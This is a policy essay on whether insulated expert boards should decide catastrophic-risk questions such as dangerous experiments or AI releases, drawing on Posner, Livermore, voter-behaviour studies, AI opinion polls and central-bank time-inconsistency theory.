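# Expert boards with limited remits for decisions on catastrophic risks

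## What an expert board with a limited remit is

An expert board with a limited remit is a standing group of specialists that a legislature or government empowers to decide one narrow class of questions. Drug regulators, nuclear regulators and central banks have roughly this form, and some scholars and policymakers want to extend it to catastrophic risks. Such a board would decide whether a laboratory may run an experiment that could start a pandemic or, under proposals made in 2026, whether a company may release a very capable AI system. Its members would work from a written mandate, and no one could remove them because of an election result or bad press.

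Writers define "catastrophic" differently. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins 2022) defines catastrophic risks as threats that could kill at least tens of millions of people, including a pandemic on the scale of Covid-19. Existential risks are the smaller class of dangers that would end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. The familiar example is an asteroid ten kilometres across. According to *The Big One* (Parson 2007), one strikes every 50 to 100 million years and would kill most or all people on Earth.

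Four more terms describe the board itself. Delegation is the transfer of a decision by a legislature or government to another body. In the Clean Air Act, for example, the US Congress left it to the Environmental Protection Agency to set limits on air pollutants. The remit is the written limit on what that body may decide, for what purpose and with which powers. The US Food and Drug Administration can keep an unsafe drug off the market, but it cannot set the drug's price. Insulation means rules on terms of office, dismissal and money that keep politicians and voters from steering individual decisions. US federal judges are strongly insulated, since they serve for life unless Congress impeaches and removes them, and Congress cannot cut their pay. Technocracy is government, or a part of it, by experts on the strength of their knowledge. Italy had a technocratic cabinet from 2011 to 2013, when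 the economist Mario Monti governed with unelected specialists. An expert board applies technocracy to a small part of government, and philosophers who favour giving more political power to people who know more would call it a limited epistocracy.

### From advice to orders

Two boards with the same members and subject can have completely different powers. The table lists these powers from weakest to strongest.

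| Power | What the body can do | Familiar example | What happens if no politician takes up its finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| To advise | Publish findings and recommendations | The US National Academies' reports on scientific questions | Nothing has to change |
| To require reports | Make others disclose what they know or plan | A securities regulator that makes listed companies publish accounts | The information comes out; conduct may stay as it was |
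| To certify | Attest that a product meets a standard | A testing laboratory's safety mark on a kettle | It depends on whether a law, an insurer or a buyer insists on the mark |
| To veto | Refuse a permission that an activity needs | A drug regulator's refusal to approve a medicine | The activity stays illegal |
| To order action | Command someone to stop, or to do something | A court injunction against a dangerous plant | The party must obey or face penalties |

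The last column gives the test for delegation. A decision is delegated, rather than advisory, if it takes legal effect without anyone else adopting it and stands until someone with the authority to overturn it does so. By this test, a body that can require reports has a delegated power, but only over information. Certification is a delegated power in some cases and not in others. A kettle without a safety mark may still be legal to sell, but no US airline may carry passengers in a type of aircraft that the Federal Aviation Administration has not certified, so refusing certification works as a veto.

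A veto also differs from an order because it can be used only when someone applies for permission. It therefore can't address risks that involve no applicant, such as an asteroid strike or a vaccine stockpile running down. Michael Livermore's *Catastrophic Risk Review* (2022), a working paper for the Institute for Law & AI, argues that government inaction is far more likely to worsen catastrophic risks than rash government action is. If that is right, a board that can only veto addresses only part of the problem, chiefly experiments and new products that an identifiable person wants to pursue.

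Courts already hold the strongest power on the list. Johnson (2017), in a chapter on dangerous science experiments, notes that they can generally order a halt to activity that puts human life at risk, but that it is difficult for a judge to establish that a speculative danger is substantial. Courts' power to compel action is weaker in practice. US law lets judges force an agency to do what it has unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed, but Livermore calls the provision nearly a dead letter because plaintiffs must prove so much to use it.

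### A review that reports and does not decide

Livermore's own remedy, which is low on the scale, is to give the job to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that checks the cost-benefit analyses behind federal agencies' draft rules. OIRA can trim or stall a rule that an agency brings to it, but its routine review does not examine cases where an agency has proposed no rule. Many catastrophic risks have no obvious agency to propose one. US authority over pandemics was split among federal agencies, states and cities, and Livermore wrote in 2022 that it was hard even to name a default agency for advanced AI.

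Under his draft executive order, OIRA would convene a working group, and each agency would send it a preliminary plan for identifying and examining the catastrophic risks within its mandate. The group would take public comments and, within 300 days of the order, recommend reforms, which could include new agency rules, legislation or research funding. It would judge each proposal by whether its benefits exceed its costs. The group could not impose its recommendations, so an agency that disagreed could carry on as before.

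OIRA's earlier attempts to prod agencies give some idea of what prodding can achieve. Under George W. Bush, the office sent agencies a dozen public requests for action, known as "prompt letters". One urged the Food and Drug Administration to go ahead with labels for trans fats, and Livermore considers it perhaps the most successful of the set. In 2011 Barack Obama ordered agencies to submit plans within 120 days for reviewing their existing rules, and they eventually found several hundred changes that promised billions of dollars in net savings. Livermore grants that the results were not overwhelming and that the same staff time might have done more good elsewhere. Agencies could also dismiss a prompt letter as the personal opinion of whoever ran OIRA that year.

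A companion proposal by Phillips-Robins would require every relevant agency to file an annual Catastrophic and Existential Risk Plan, with expert estimates of each risk's probability and size, the uncertainty in those estimates, and measures to reduce the risk. The plan is meant partly to attract congressional attention and outside political pressure. A reporting duty therefore works through politics, by alerting voters and legislators to the risks, while advocates of a board that makes decisions want the board to work even when voters and legislators aren't paying attention.

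OIRA is also not insulated from changes of president. Donald Trump's first administration ordered agencies to rescind two rules for every new one, but did not tell them to maximise net benefits, which had been OIRA's usual standard. The official estimate of the damage done by a tonne of carbon dioxide included harm worldwide under Obama, only harm within the United States under Trump, and worldwide harm again under Joe Biden. Livermore's draft order would not protect a catastrophic-risk review from such changes.

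### Posner's court and his review board

An earlier proposal, which dealt with much larger risks, came from Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge and a founder of the economic analysis of law, who published *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* in 2004. He thought that asteroids, particle-accelerator accidents, abrupt climate change and bioterrorism all received too little attention, partly because people find it hard to take very small probabilities seriously and partly because few lawyers and politicians understand the science.

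Posner's clearest case was the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory, which smashes gold nuclei together. Some physicists had raised the possibility that a collision might produce a "strangelet", a clump of exotic matter that would convert everything it touched and shrink the Earth to a dense ball about 100 metres wide, though most experts considered the chance vanishingly small. *Anti-Prognostication* (Stone 2005) recounts that the laboratory itself picked the four people who assessed the danger, a theoretician and three particle physicists, all of whom arguably had careers that stood to gain from the collider's success. Posner was concerned that the people who understood the experiment had a stake in it and that people without a stake could not check their assessment. He wanted neutral experts to weigh the costs and benefits before anyone paid for an upgrade.

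Jeffrey Rosen (2004), in *Risky Business*, a hostile review in *Slate*, gives the fullest short list of Posner's remedies. According to Rosen, Posner proposed a "science court" of experts to review dangerous government research projects, and a federal review board that would forbid any research posing an "undue risk" to human survival. Scholarly reviews only partly support this account. St. Cyr (2006), in *Catastrophe*, a notice in the *Natural Resources Journal*, describes the science court as a specialised court with trial and appellate levels, which differs from a panel that vets projects. As for the review board, Wiener (2005), in *Book Reviews*, lists "catastrophe-risk review" of new science projects, and St. Cyr mentions a congressional review of future projects. Neither reports a power to forbid research, so Rosen's account is the only one of the three that supports it.

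Posner was ambivalent about the science court. In a passage quoted on the Bayesian Investor Blog (2005), he doubted that the nearest existing model, a specialised appeals court for patent cases, had done better than the generalist courts before it. Stone reads the proposals as hypothetical, meant for discussion rather than immediate action.

Wiener reports that Posner counted only threats to all human survival, or to all life on Earth, as true catastrophes, so even the 1918 influenza, which killed 20 to 40 million people, did not qualify. A board that kept to this definition would have no authority over an experiment that could cause a similar pandemic. The board would also have to decide how much risk of extinction is too much, because its remit covers only "undue" risk.

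### What Parson found wrong with the arithmetic

Posner answered that question with cost-benefit analysis, which he applied to the collider. He put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion by counting 12 billion lives, half of them future ones, at a deliberately low $50,000 each. With an assumed 1 in 10 million chance of disaster a year, the expected loss is $60 million a year, or about $500 million over the collider's ten-year life after discounting at 3 percent. Building and running the collider cost $1.7 billion, and Posner guessed that its benefits were worth $2.1 billion. Including the risk of a strangelet disaster therefore turns a net gain of $400 million into a net loss of $100 million.

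Parson agreed that all four risks deserved more effort, but he thought these figures could be used to support almost any verdict. A study at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, put the upper bound on the strangelet risk at 1 in 500 million a year, which reduces the expected loss from $500 million to $10 million. The lowest bound from Brookhaven's assessors reduces it to $10,000. A more conventional value for each life instead multiplies Posner's figure by 40 to 100, to at least $20 billion. The benefits are just as uncertain. If they are $200 million a year rather than $250 million, the collider fails a cost-benefit test even when the strangelet risk is left out.

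Parson also faulted a shortcut that Posner called inverse cost-benefit analysis. It divides the yearly spending against a disaster by the loss the disaster would cause, which gives the probability that the spending implies. For an asteroid that kills 1.5 billion people, $4 million of spending against a $3 quadrillion loss implies odds of about 1 in 800 million a year. Astronomers' estimates are nearer 1 in 250,000, so the spending looks far too low. Parson accepted that conclusion but objected that the ratio compares totals, when a sensible budget depends on how much the next dollar would reduce the risk. If spending E reduces the probability P of a loss L according to P = kE^(−a), where k is a constant and a measures how well the spending works, then the total burden, E + PL, is smallest when E/L = aP. Posner's ratio omits a, so it is correct only if a equals 1. If spending cannot reduce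 the danger, a is 0 and the right amount to spend is zero, however large the loss.

These faults might be repairable. Parson's deeper objection is that decisions about the collider and bioterrorism depend on what kind of society people want and how they weigh knowledge against prudence and liberty against security. Adding up what individuals would pay, he argues, does not capture that choice. He expected the numbers to serve mainly to justify decisions already made for other reasons. He had some sympathy for tighter controls against bioterrorism but was "deeply skeptical about who to trust" with the decisions, especially since some of the evidence would have to stay secret.

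Rosen wrote more bluntly that Posner was "addicted to the rule of experts" and had contempt for democratic politics, which Rosen considered the only place where people who see risk differently can settle their differences. Yet Rosen also says that the public judges danger by feeling and would keep demanding irrational spending, which concedes a good part of Posner's premise. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff (2005) wrote in *Thinking about the indeterminate* that Posner took a benign view of science courts, but that a cynic would expect scientists to favour a court in which they judge their own disputes by the methods they know best. Posner himself made this complaint about Brookhaven. A science court staffed from the same small field would have the same fault unless someone found experts who understood the physics and had no stake in it.

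Defenders of such boards rest their case on three claims. The first is that the board escapes harmful pressure, but at Brookhaven the pressure Posner feared came from the experts' own careers, and insulating them from voters would not have removed it. The second is that its members know more than politicians do. They surely know more about particle physics, but it is much less clear that they know more about a probability nobody can measure. The third is that a narrow remit keeps the board safe, because specialists who may decide only one thing cannot do much harm outside it. This depends on how the remit is worded, and in Posner's scheme the word "undue" left most of the decision open.

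## How elections and public opinion affect decisions about rare disasters

The claim that a board escapes harmful pressure rests on the assumption that voters push politicians into bad decisions about rare disasters. Suppose a president spends $100 million on strengthening the levees around a city. Taxpayers pay this year, and other programmes get less money. The benefit is preventing a flood, perhaps fifteen years later under a different president. If high water comes and the levees hold, residents can't see the flood they would have had behind the old levees. If the president instead skips the levees and sends out cheques after the flood, people can see how much they received and who sent it. A politician who wants to be re-elected may therefore underprepare even if he knows that the levees cost less than the flood.

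### What relief and preparedness earn in votes

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested this reasoning on the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For some 3,100 counties, they matched the governing party's share of the vote with federal spending records and a database of damage from storms, floods, fires and earthquakes. Relief meant money spent after a disaster, such as payments to farmers for lost crops. Preparedness meant money spent beforehand, for example on flood control or hurricane planning. Leaving aside random error, they fitted this equation:

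V = β₁D + β₂R + β₃P + β₄V₀ + c + t

V is the governing party's vote share in a county and V₀ is its share at the previous election. D, R and P are damage, relief spending and preparedness spending per person over the three years before the vote, on a logarithmic scale. The term c accounts for permanent differences between counties, and t accounts for national conditions that year. The estimates of β₂ and β₃ therefore depend on how spending changed within a county compared with changes elsewhere.

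The estimate for relief, β₂, was 0.454, which means that the governing party gains about 0.77 percentage points of the vote in a county when relief there rises from $1 to $10 per person. A 1 percent rise in relief nationwide costs about $122 million over four years and wins the party roughly 4,500 votes, or one vote for every $27,000. The estimate for preparedness was −0.136, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

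To estimate the value of preparedness, Healy and Malhotra compared the damage in each county with what the government had spent there over the previous two election cycles. A 1 percent increase in preparedness spending was associated with a 0.105 percent fall in damage. Since damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, spending another $6.7 million would prevent about $49.4 million of damage, or $7.37 for each dollar. Flood defences also keep working in later cycles, though less well as they age. Assuming 4 percent interest and 6 percent yearly depreciation, the total benefit is about $15 per dollar. By these figures, the $27,000 of relief spending that wins one vote would prevent about $400,000 of damage if spent on preparedness, but would win no votes. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

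The $15 is an average. If the government had already funded the most urgent projects, the next one would save less. Healy and Malhotra did not claim to know the best mix of relief and preparedness.

Healy and Malhotra also found that voters did not reward preparedness projects that started and finished within one presidential term. This is evidence against part of the levee story, that the trouble is benefits arriving under a later president. Larger projects won no votes either. Money paid directly to individuals did win votes, but collective relief, such as clearing debris, did not. Almost all preparedness spending is collective. Healy and Malhotra had no measure of news coverage, so they could not test whether voters had heard of the projects.

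### Whether voters reject prevention or never hear of it

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, argue that political scientists drew the wrong conclusion from those votes. In 2021 they surveyed 2,932 American adults, warned them that extra spending might require higher taxes, and asked whether prevention or relief should come first. Sixty-nine percent chose prevention and 20 percent chose relief. Clear majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also chose prevention.

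The same people then rated an imaginary governor who was running for re-election. In some versions the governor had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief, and in others the governor had declined to. Raising spending on prevention helped the governor 3.3 times as much as raising spending on relief. Results from real referendums give some support to this finding. Between 1990 and 2022, voters passed 82 percent of the state referendums that legislatures proposed solely on disaster preparedness, compared with 75 percent of legislative referendums in general, although only 11 were solely on preparedness.

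Both sets of findings can be true, because Gilens and colleagues told respondents exactly what the governor had done, whereas a voter in 1996 may never have heard of a flood-control grant in her county. The 3.3 figure is not a forecast of real elections, since respondents paid no taxes to the imaginary governor and the sample was not random. Still, the 69 percent figure is hard to reconcile with the view that the public cares only about relief.

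Other research also suggests that voters lack information. Gilens and colleagues cite a study in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. According to Washington University in St. Louis's summary of Michael Bechtel's research (WashU, 2021), people oppose preparedness spending because they lack information about its advantages or are misinformed about them, not because they lack experience with disasters. Gasper and Reeves (2011) studied elections for governor and president from 1970 to 2006 and found that voters punish leaders for storm damage but react far more strongly to what the leaders do about it.

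If voters would reward prevention once they knew about it, an annual public report of the kind Phillips-Robins proposed might fix much of the problem, and there would be less reason to take the decision away from politicians. The survey evidence suggests that voters would reward prevention of floods, storms and epidemics. That evidence may not apply to unprecedented disasters, which people find harder to picture and which no governor can claim to have prevented before.

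### Overreaction after a vivid disaster

Voters can also demand too much protection. One cause is the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge how likely an event is by how easily an example comes to mind. This makes a recent, heavily televised disaster seem more likely than a forgotten one. Another cause is dread, the fear of hazards that seem uncontrollable, involuntary and able to kill many people at once. People dread nuclear reactors far more than cars, though cars kill far more people.

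*Low Probability Events and Determining Acceptable Risk* (Jackson and Kunreuther, 1981) describes how an accident changes the way people respond to unlikely losses. Below some threshold, people often treat a small chance as if it were zero and take no precautions, even when the loss would ruin them. After an accident, they focus on the size of the loss and want extensive protection, such as large amounts of insurance. Yet when pressed, they often say that the chance of a repeat is the same as before or lower.

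Healy and Malhotra give the example of California's Central Valley, where experts called the levees a "ticking time bomb" in January 2005, but large-scale work began only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. The next year, 64 percent of Californian voters approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control. The levees had been just as weak before Katrina, so the vote was hardly an overreaction. Airline security after the attacks of 11 September 2001 is a more likely example of overreaction. Healy and Malhotra suggest it may have received too much attention because voters could see it.

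Public concern also fades after a disaster. In late 2006, 30 percent of New Orleans residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. In mid-2008, when a poll asked a slightly different question, only 2 percent of the city's voters named flood protection as their top concern. Something similar had happened after Hurricane Betsy in 1965. The federal government began to improve the city's flood defences, but the completion date slipped from 1978 to 1991 and then to 2008, so the work was unfinished when Katrina struck in 2005.

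This is the best evidence for insulation. A body with a guaranteed budget and long terms of office might have finished the levees after voters had lost interest, but it would have needed the power to order construction, not just a veto.

### Why politicians build regulators that react

In *Reforming Risk Regulation*, a discussion paper for the Brookings Institution, the economist Roger Noll (1996) studies how elected officials respond to these swings. He starts from the fact that neither citizens nor their representatives can tell how dangerous a chemical or a reactor is. Politicians must therefore rely on experts to assess the danger, and they cannot judge afterwards whether the experts did well. Politicians can regulate before anyone knows how serious the hazard is, and perhaps waste a great deal of money, or wait until the harm is plain, when it may be too late.

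Noll argues that politicians avoid the choice by designing regulators that leave industry fairly free until enough people become alarmed, and then turn strict. Procedural rules produce this behaviour. A drug company has to prove that a new medicine is safe and effective, but Congress made the Environmental Protection Agency prove that a new industrial chemical is dangerous. In the early years of nuclear power, environmentalists and electricity customers had no right to take part in licensing, and the Atomic Energy Commission never refused a licence or delayed one significantly. Congress then gave environmentalists a right to be heard, and in Noll's account licensing became so slow and strict that nuclear power stopped being commercially viable. Several safety laws also make regulators give priority to outside petitions, which lets the most worried people set the agenda.

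Interested parties can stir up public worry. In the nineteenth century, investors in direct-current electricity persuaded several US states to believe the false claim that alternating current was more dangerous, which delayed the better technology for years.

Reformers had proposed a specialised court to hear appeals against safety regulations, a yearly cap on the total cost of new ones, and a super-regulator with power over other agencies' priorities, much like a stronger OIRA. Noll saw a reasonable case for each but thought they all conflicted with democratic responsiveness. He argued that regulation is inconsistent because citizens' demands are inconsistent and politicians built the system to follow them. When experts refuse protection that people have asked for, people cannot tell whether the experts know better or have betrayed them. Noll considered this suspicion rational, since anyone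 who knows more than the person they work for can take advantage, and he thought lessons in statistics would not remove it. Voters then blame the politicians who set up the system, and Noll predicted that a reform that makes politicians look "heartlessly unresponsive" is "unlikely to endure".

His own remedy leaves politicians in charge. He would give agencies more money to find hazards early and publicise the results, including reassuring ones, so that the government has more influence over which risk people worry about next.

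Noll supports this argument with examples but does not test it, and it applies best to a body that denies people protection. A board that could veto dangerous experiments would mostly impose protection, which is more likely to anger the applicants than the public. It would face the backlash he describes when it approved something people feared. For example, Posner's review board would have faced that backlash if it had cleared the Brookhaven collider while newspapers were writing about strangelets.

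### What experts leave out

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that fear makes people neglect probability, and that governments should therefore rely more on specialists and cost-benefit analysis. The psychologist Paul Slovic, who did much of the early research on dread, and the law professor Dan Kahan replied that lay people consider not only the expected number of deaths but also whether those at risk agreed to it, whether they share in the benefits, and whether anyone has the hazard under control. Someone can therefore accept the risk of skiing and object to a smaller risk from a nearby waste dump without misjudging the size of either.

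Sunstein replied that governments should respect people's values but not their factual mistakes. This rule is sensible but hard to apply, because Kahan's research suggests that people's values influence which facts they accept.

Jackson and Kunreuther make a related point about expected loss, the measure Posner applied to the collider. A policy that leads to ten deaths every year and one that leads to 10,000 deaths once in a thousand years both have an expected loss of ten deaths a year, but many people would choose the first because it rules out the catastrophe. Some would choose it even if it led to a few more deaths on average. Economics cannot settle whose preference should count, and an analysis like Posner's treats the two policies as equal.

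If lay people contribute values that experts leave out, a board could include them and still keep lobbyists away. *Environmental Risk and Democratic Process*, a 1989 review by Fiorino, reports a similar suggestion by Harvey Brooks, a scholar of science policy. Brooks thought citizens' juries or commissions could study a technical dispute in depth and question the experts while sheltered from lobbying and the press. He wanted to use them only for selected issues, and his criteria ruled out referendums.

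Experts can also be wrong about the facts when the public is right to worry. According to Jackson and Kunreuther, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an independent board, required every reactor to have an emergency cooling system. Once satisfied with the system, it left core overheating off the list of accidents it tested designs against. In March 1975 a serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama nearly caused the core to overheat. The commission ordered better fire protection but rejected the argument that the fire showed a core could overheat. Regulators dismissed public concern as irrational.

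In March 1979 a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania overheated and partly melted after operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. Little radiation escaped. The commission had treated a small probability as zero, a mistake that psychologists find in lay people, and it had continued to do so after the fire. A public hearing could have led the commission to reconsider the risk of overheating, though the public's estimate of the danger was not necessarily accurate.

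### Which way voters push on AI

Insulating a board from voters removes pressure for caution as well as pressure for speed, so the effect on safety depends on which one voters favour. On AI, they mostly want caution. In the simplest surveys, pollsters ask about pace, as in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Other pollsters mention a drawback of caution. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, describes a Fox News survey that mentioned competition with China, and Gallup asked people to choose between safety rules and speed.

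| Survey | Who answered | Choice offered | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 17–23 February 2026 | US adults | AI is advancing too quickly, at about the right pace, too slowly; not sure | 63%, 19%, 2%; 16% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026, in the Los Angeles Times | US adults | AI is developing too fast, about right, too slow | 64%, 27%, 8% |
| Fox News, December 2025, in Balara | Registered voters | A careful approach to manage risks, or rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China | 8 in 10, 2 in 10 |
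| Gallup | US adults | Keep rules for safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible even with fewer rules; unsure | About 80%, 9%; 11% |

The majority for caution is larger in the two surveys that mention a cost. Some of that is probably due to the wording, since these questions offer no middle answer and "careful" is an easy word to agree with. The figures on pace also vary, from half of voters in a poll reported in *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) to 71 percent of Americans in an Economist/YouGov poll reported in *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (Tech Newsday, 2026).

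Hearing arguments against regulation does not seem to reverse people's support for it. In the summer of 2025, the Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland surveyed 1,202 adults. They were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still favoured all five regulatory proposals before Congress that the survey covered. A September 2026 poll in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans want to slow AI development but not to stop it. But over half of voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI, Mousicos (2026) reports in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*.

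The federal government is less cautious than these voters. Donald Trump has resisted a slowdown, arguing that it would give China an advantage, and in the AP-NORC survey 67 percent of adults disapproved of his handling of AI. The companies' position is less clear, because some of their own leaders have called for a slowdown to let regulation catch up. If a law insulated a board from voters but the White House and the industry could still influence it, the board's decisions might become less safe, because it could lose its main source of pressure for caution while still facing pressure for speed.

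The record on disaster preparedness suggests, however, that poll answers are weak evidence of how people will vote. *AI Polling Memo* (2026), from the advocacy group Public Citizen, cites a survey in which 76 percent of voters preferred a candidate who would regulate AI "because the risks it poses are so large". That wording gave respondents a reason to choose the answer, and the result doesn't show how many people would change their vote over AI.

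Public worry about AI is also not mainly about catastrophe. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026) reports that eight in ten adults want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, and that as many want it to protect workers. In early 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49 percent of Americans opposed new data centres in their area and 21 percent favoured them. A politician could satisfy many of these people by blocking a data centre or protecting truck drivers' jobs, without doing anything about the release of a dangerous model. Fox News also found little agreement on who should regulate AI, so the polls don't show public support for an expert board.

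A board could benefit from public caution without following every change in public mood if the law shielded it only from pressure to be less cautious. The law could stop politicians from dismissing board members who refuse a release, while letting citizens petition the board to reconsider an approval and letting legislators set stricter limits than the board's. Competitors could abuse the petitions to delay a safe product, much as the direct-current investors used public fear, so the board would need the power to reject weak petitions quickly. The protection for refusals would matter most after several quiet years, when voters had stopped paying attention, as they did in New Orleans, but the companies applying for permission were still paying attention.

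## How delegation lets a government keep its promise

Even without pressure from elections or frightened voters, a government can mishandle disasters because it cannot convincingly promise what it will do later. The economists Kydland and Prescott (1977) illustrated this in *Rules Rather than Discretion* with the example of a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. Once people have built there, however, dams and levees to protect them are worth the cost. A government that always does what is best at the time will therefore build the levees, and people who know this will build the houses. If the government could convincingly promise never to build levees, nobody would move in. Unlike in New Orleans, where levees were left unfinished because voters lost interest, the government here builds levees that should never have been needed, even though each of its decisions was the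 best one at the time.

Economists call the problem time inconsistency, which means that the best promise to make is no longer the best one to keep when it falls due. This happens even if officials weigh the whole future correctly, because they ignore how expectations of their decision affected what people did earlier, which can no longer be changed. Kydland and Prescott wrote that "it is hard to fault a policymaker acting consistently", meaning one who always chooses what is best at the time.

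### Why governments inflate after promising not to

Economists have worked the problem out most fully for inflation. Workers and employers agree wages for the coming year based on the price rises they expect. If prices rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheaper in real terms, firms hire more people and unemployment falls. Surprise inflation also reduces the real value of the government's debt. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, note that the US government owed about $1 trillion in 1981, so each 1 percent of surprise inflation reduced that value by about $10 billion. A government that has promised stable prices is therefore tempted to break the promise once people have signed their contracts.

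Barro and Gordon write the cost to society in any year as

z = (a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ)

where π is the inflation rate and πᵉ is the rate people expected. The number a measures how much inflation hurts, and b measures the benefit from each point of surprise. The policymaker chooses π after people have formed their expectations, so πᵉ is already fixed. A small rise in inflation adds aπ to the cost and takes away b, so the policymaker stops where aπ = b, which gives

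π = b/a

People can make the same calculation, so they expect inflation of b/a. The surprise is then zero, and society suffers the inflation without any of the benefits. Economists call this excess inflation the inflation bias.

If a = 1 and b = 4, with inflation measured in percent, inflation is 4 percent and the cost is 8. A policymaker who could bind himself to zero inflation would reduce the cost to 0. If people believed in zero inflation and the policymaker then chose 4 percent, the cost would be −8, a net gain. Society does best that year if the policymaker promises zero inflation, is believed, and then breaks the promise, so people who understand his position don't believe him.

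The argument holds even if politicians are not selfish. In *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model*, Barro and Gordon (1983) assume that the policymaker wants exactly what the public wants. Inflation in their model is still too high, so electing better people would not help.

A policymaker's concern for his reputation might make his promise credible. Suppose that after a broken promise people expect 4 percent inflation for a year before they trust him again. Breaking a promise of zero inflation then gains him 8 this year and loses him 8 next year. Because he gives next year's loss less weight, the punishment is slightly too weak to make that promise credible, but he can credibly promise a higher rate. If q is the weight he gives to next year's losses, the lowest such rate is (b/a)(1 − q)/(1 + q), which is about 0.2 percent when q is 0.9 and about 1.3 percent when q is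 0.5. A politician who may lose office next year probably has a low q.

In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, Rogoff (1985) proposed handing the decision to someone who dislikes inflation more than society does. In the example, a central banker who acts as if a were 4 will choose 1 percent inflation instead of 4, and people will expect 1 percent. Society, whose a is still 1, then bears a loss of 0.5 instead of 8. But a banker who cared only about inflation would let unemployment rise very high to hold prices down when, for example, oil prices jumped. Rogoff therefore concluded that the ideal banker gives inflation a large but finite weight.

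The economist Lars Svensson later found a way to avoid most of this drawback. *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* shows that a government can appoint a banker with ordinary preferences and set the inflation target below the ideal rate by the size of the bias. In his simpler case, where unemployment does not persist from year to year, this removes the bias without making unemployment less stable. For an expert board, this suggests that a well-written remit can achieve some of what Rogoff relied on the banker's temperament to achieve.

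### A laboratory that nobody wants to close

The same reasoning applies to a catastrophe. Suppose a developer is building a laboratory to study dangerous pathogens, and an escape would cost the public 50,000 units. Without special precautions the chance of an escape is 1 in 1,000, so the expected loss is 50. For 5 units the developer can reduce the chance to 1 in 10,000 and the expected loss to 5, but only by building the precautions in from the start. The public would bear the loss, so the developer has no reason of its own to pay for them.

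The government announces that it will close any laboratory built without the precautions. Once an unprotected laboratory is finished, however, closing it would waste 100 units to avoid an expected loss of 50, so even a well-meaning government would leave it open. The developer foresees this and spends nothing on precautions.

Now suppose the law gives the decision to a board that will close any unprotected laboratory, whatever it cost to build. The developer believes the threat and spends the 5.

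| | Precautions | Expected loss from an escape | Waste from closure | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government decides when the laboratory is finished | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| The board threatens closure and the developer believes it | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| The board threatens closure and the developer ignores it | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The board saves 40 units when its threat works, without having to close anything. When the threat fails, the board has to close a finished laboratory, giving up 100 units to prevent a loss of 50. That looks wrong at the time, but it is justified by its effect on developers who have yet to build their laboratories. A board that applied Posner's cost-benefit test separately to each finished laboratory would leave this one open, as the government would, so developers would have no reason to believe its threat.

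Compared with a government that never closes anything, the board gains 40 for each developer who complies and loses 50 for each one who does not. It is therefore worth having only if fewer than about 44 percent of developers fail to comply.

Rogoff's proposal also applies here. A board member who gives disasters more than twice the weight society does will want to close the unprotected laboratory. One who gives them more than 20 times the weight will also want to close the protected laboratory, since 20 times that laboratory's expected loss of 5 is 100. The developer would then lose the laboratory with or without precautions, and would have no reason to pay for them. The most fearful candidates are therefore poor choices for the board.

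An inflexible board can also do harm in an emergency. If an epidemic broke out and only this laboratory could make a vaccine, closing it might waste 1,000 units instead of 100. An override would let politicians keep it open, but each use would give the next developer more reason to ignore the threat.

### Cheaper ways to make the threat believable

In this example, though, the government may not need a board. It could fine an unprotected laboratory 6 units, which is more than the precautions cost. A fine transfers money without destroying anything, so the government would be willing to impose it. Closure is needed when a developer gains more by skipping precautions than the largest fine it could be made to pay, perhaps because the first company to finish takes most of the market.

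The government could also decide earlier. Suppose the finished laboratory is worth 100 but costs 80 to build. Before construction starts, refusing an unsafe design gives up a net benefit of only 20 and avoids an expected loss of 50. An ordinary government would be willing to refuse, just as it might ban houses on the flood plain before anyone had built one. The commitment problem appears only after the developer has spent the 80. An early permit works well if inspectors can judge safety from the plans, as they often can with a building. It works less well for an AI model, because the developer pays for most of the training before anyone can test what the model can do.

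A reputation for closing unprotected laboratories could also make the government's threat credible. If the government closes one, it loses 50, but it gains 40 from each later developer who takes the threat seriously. Ignoring interest, it is ahead after two more laboratories. A government that licenses a dozen a year might therefore manage without a board. One that expects a single such project every decade would leave most of the benefit to its successors, so an insulated board is most useful for projects that are dangerous, expensive and rare.

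### What happened when governments freed their central banks

Central banks provide the main evidence on whether this kind of delegation works. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti's *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* scored the legal independence of central banks in 72 countries over four decades. Because politicians may ignore the law, it also counted how often each country replaced its central bank governor and surveyed specialists in 23 countries about how independent the bank was in practice.

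*Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compared 16 rich countries. Those whose politicians controlled the central bank tended to have higher and more variable inflation. Political control had little visible effect on growth, unemployment or real interest rates, or on how much growth and unemployment varied. If the comparison is right, countries with independent banks got lower inflation without the more variable employment that Rogoff had warned about.

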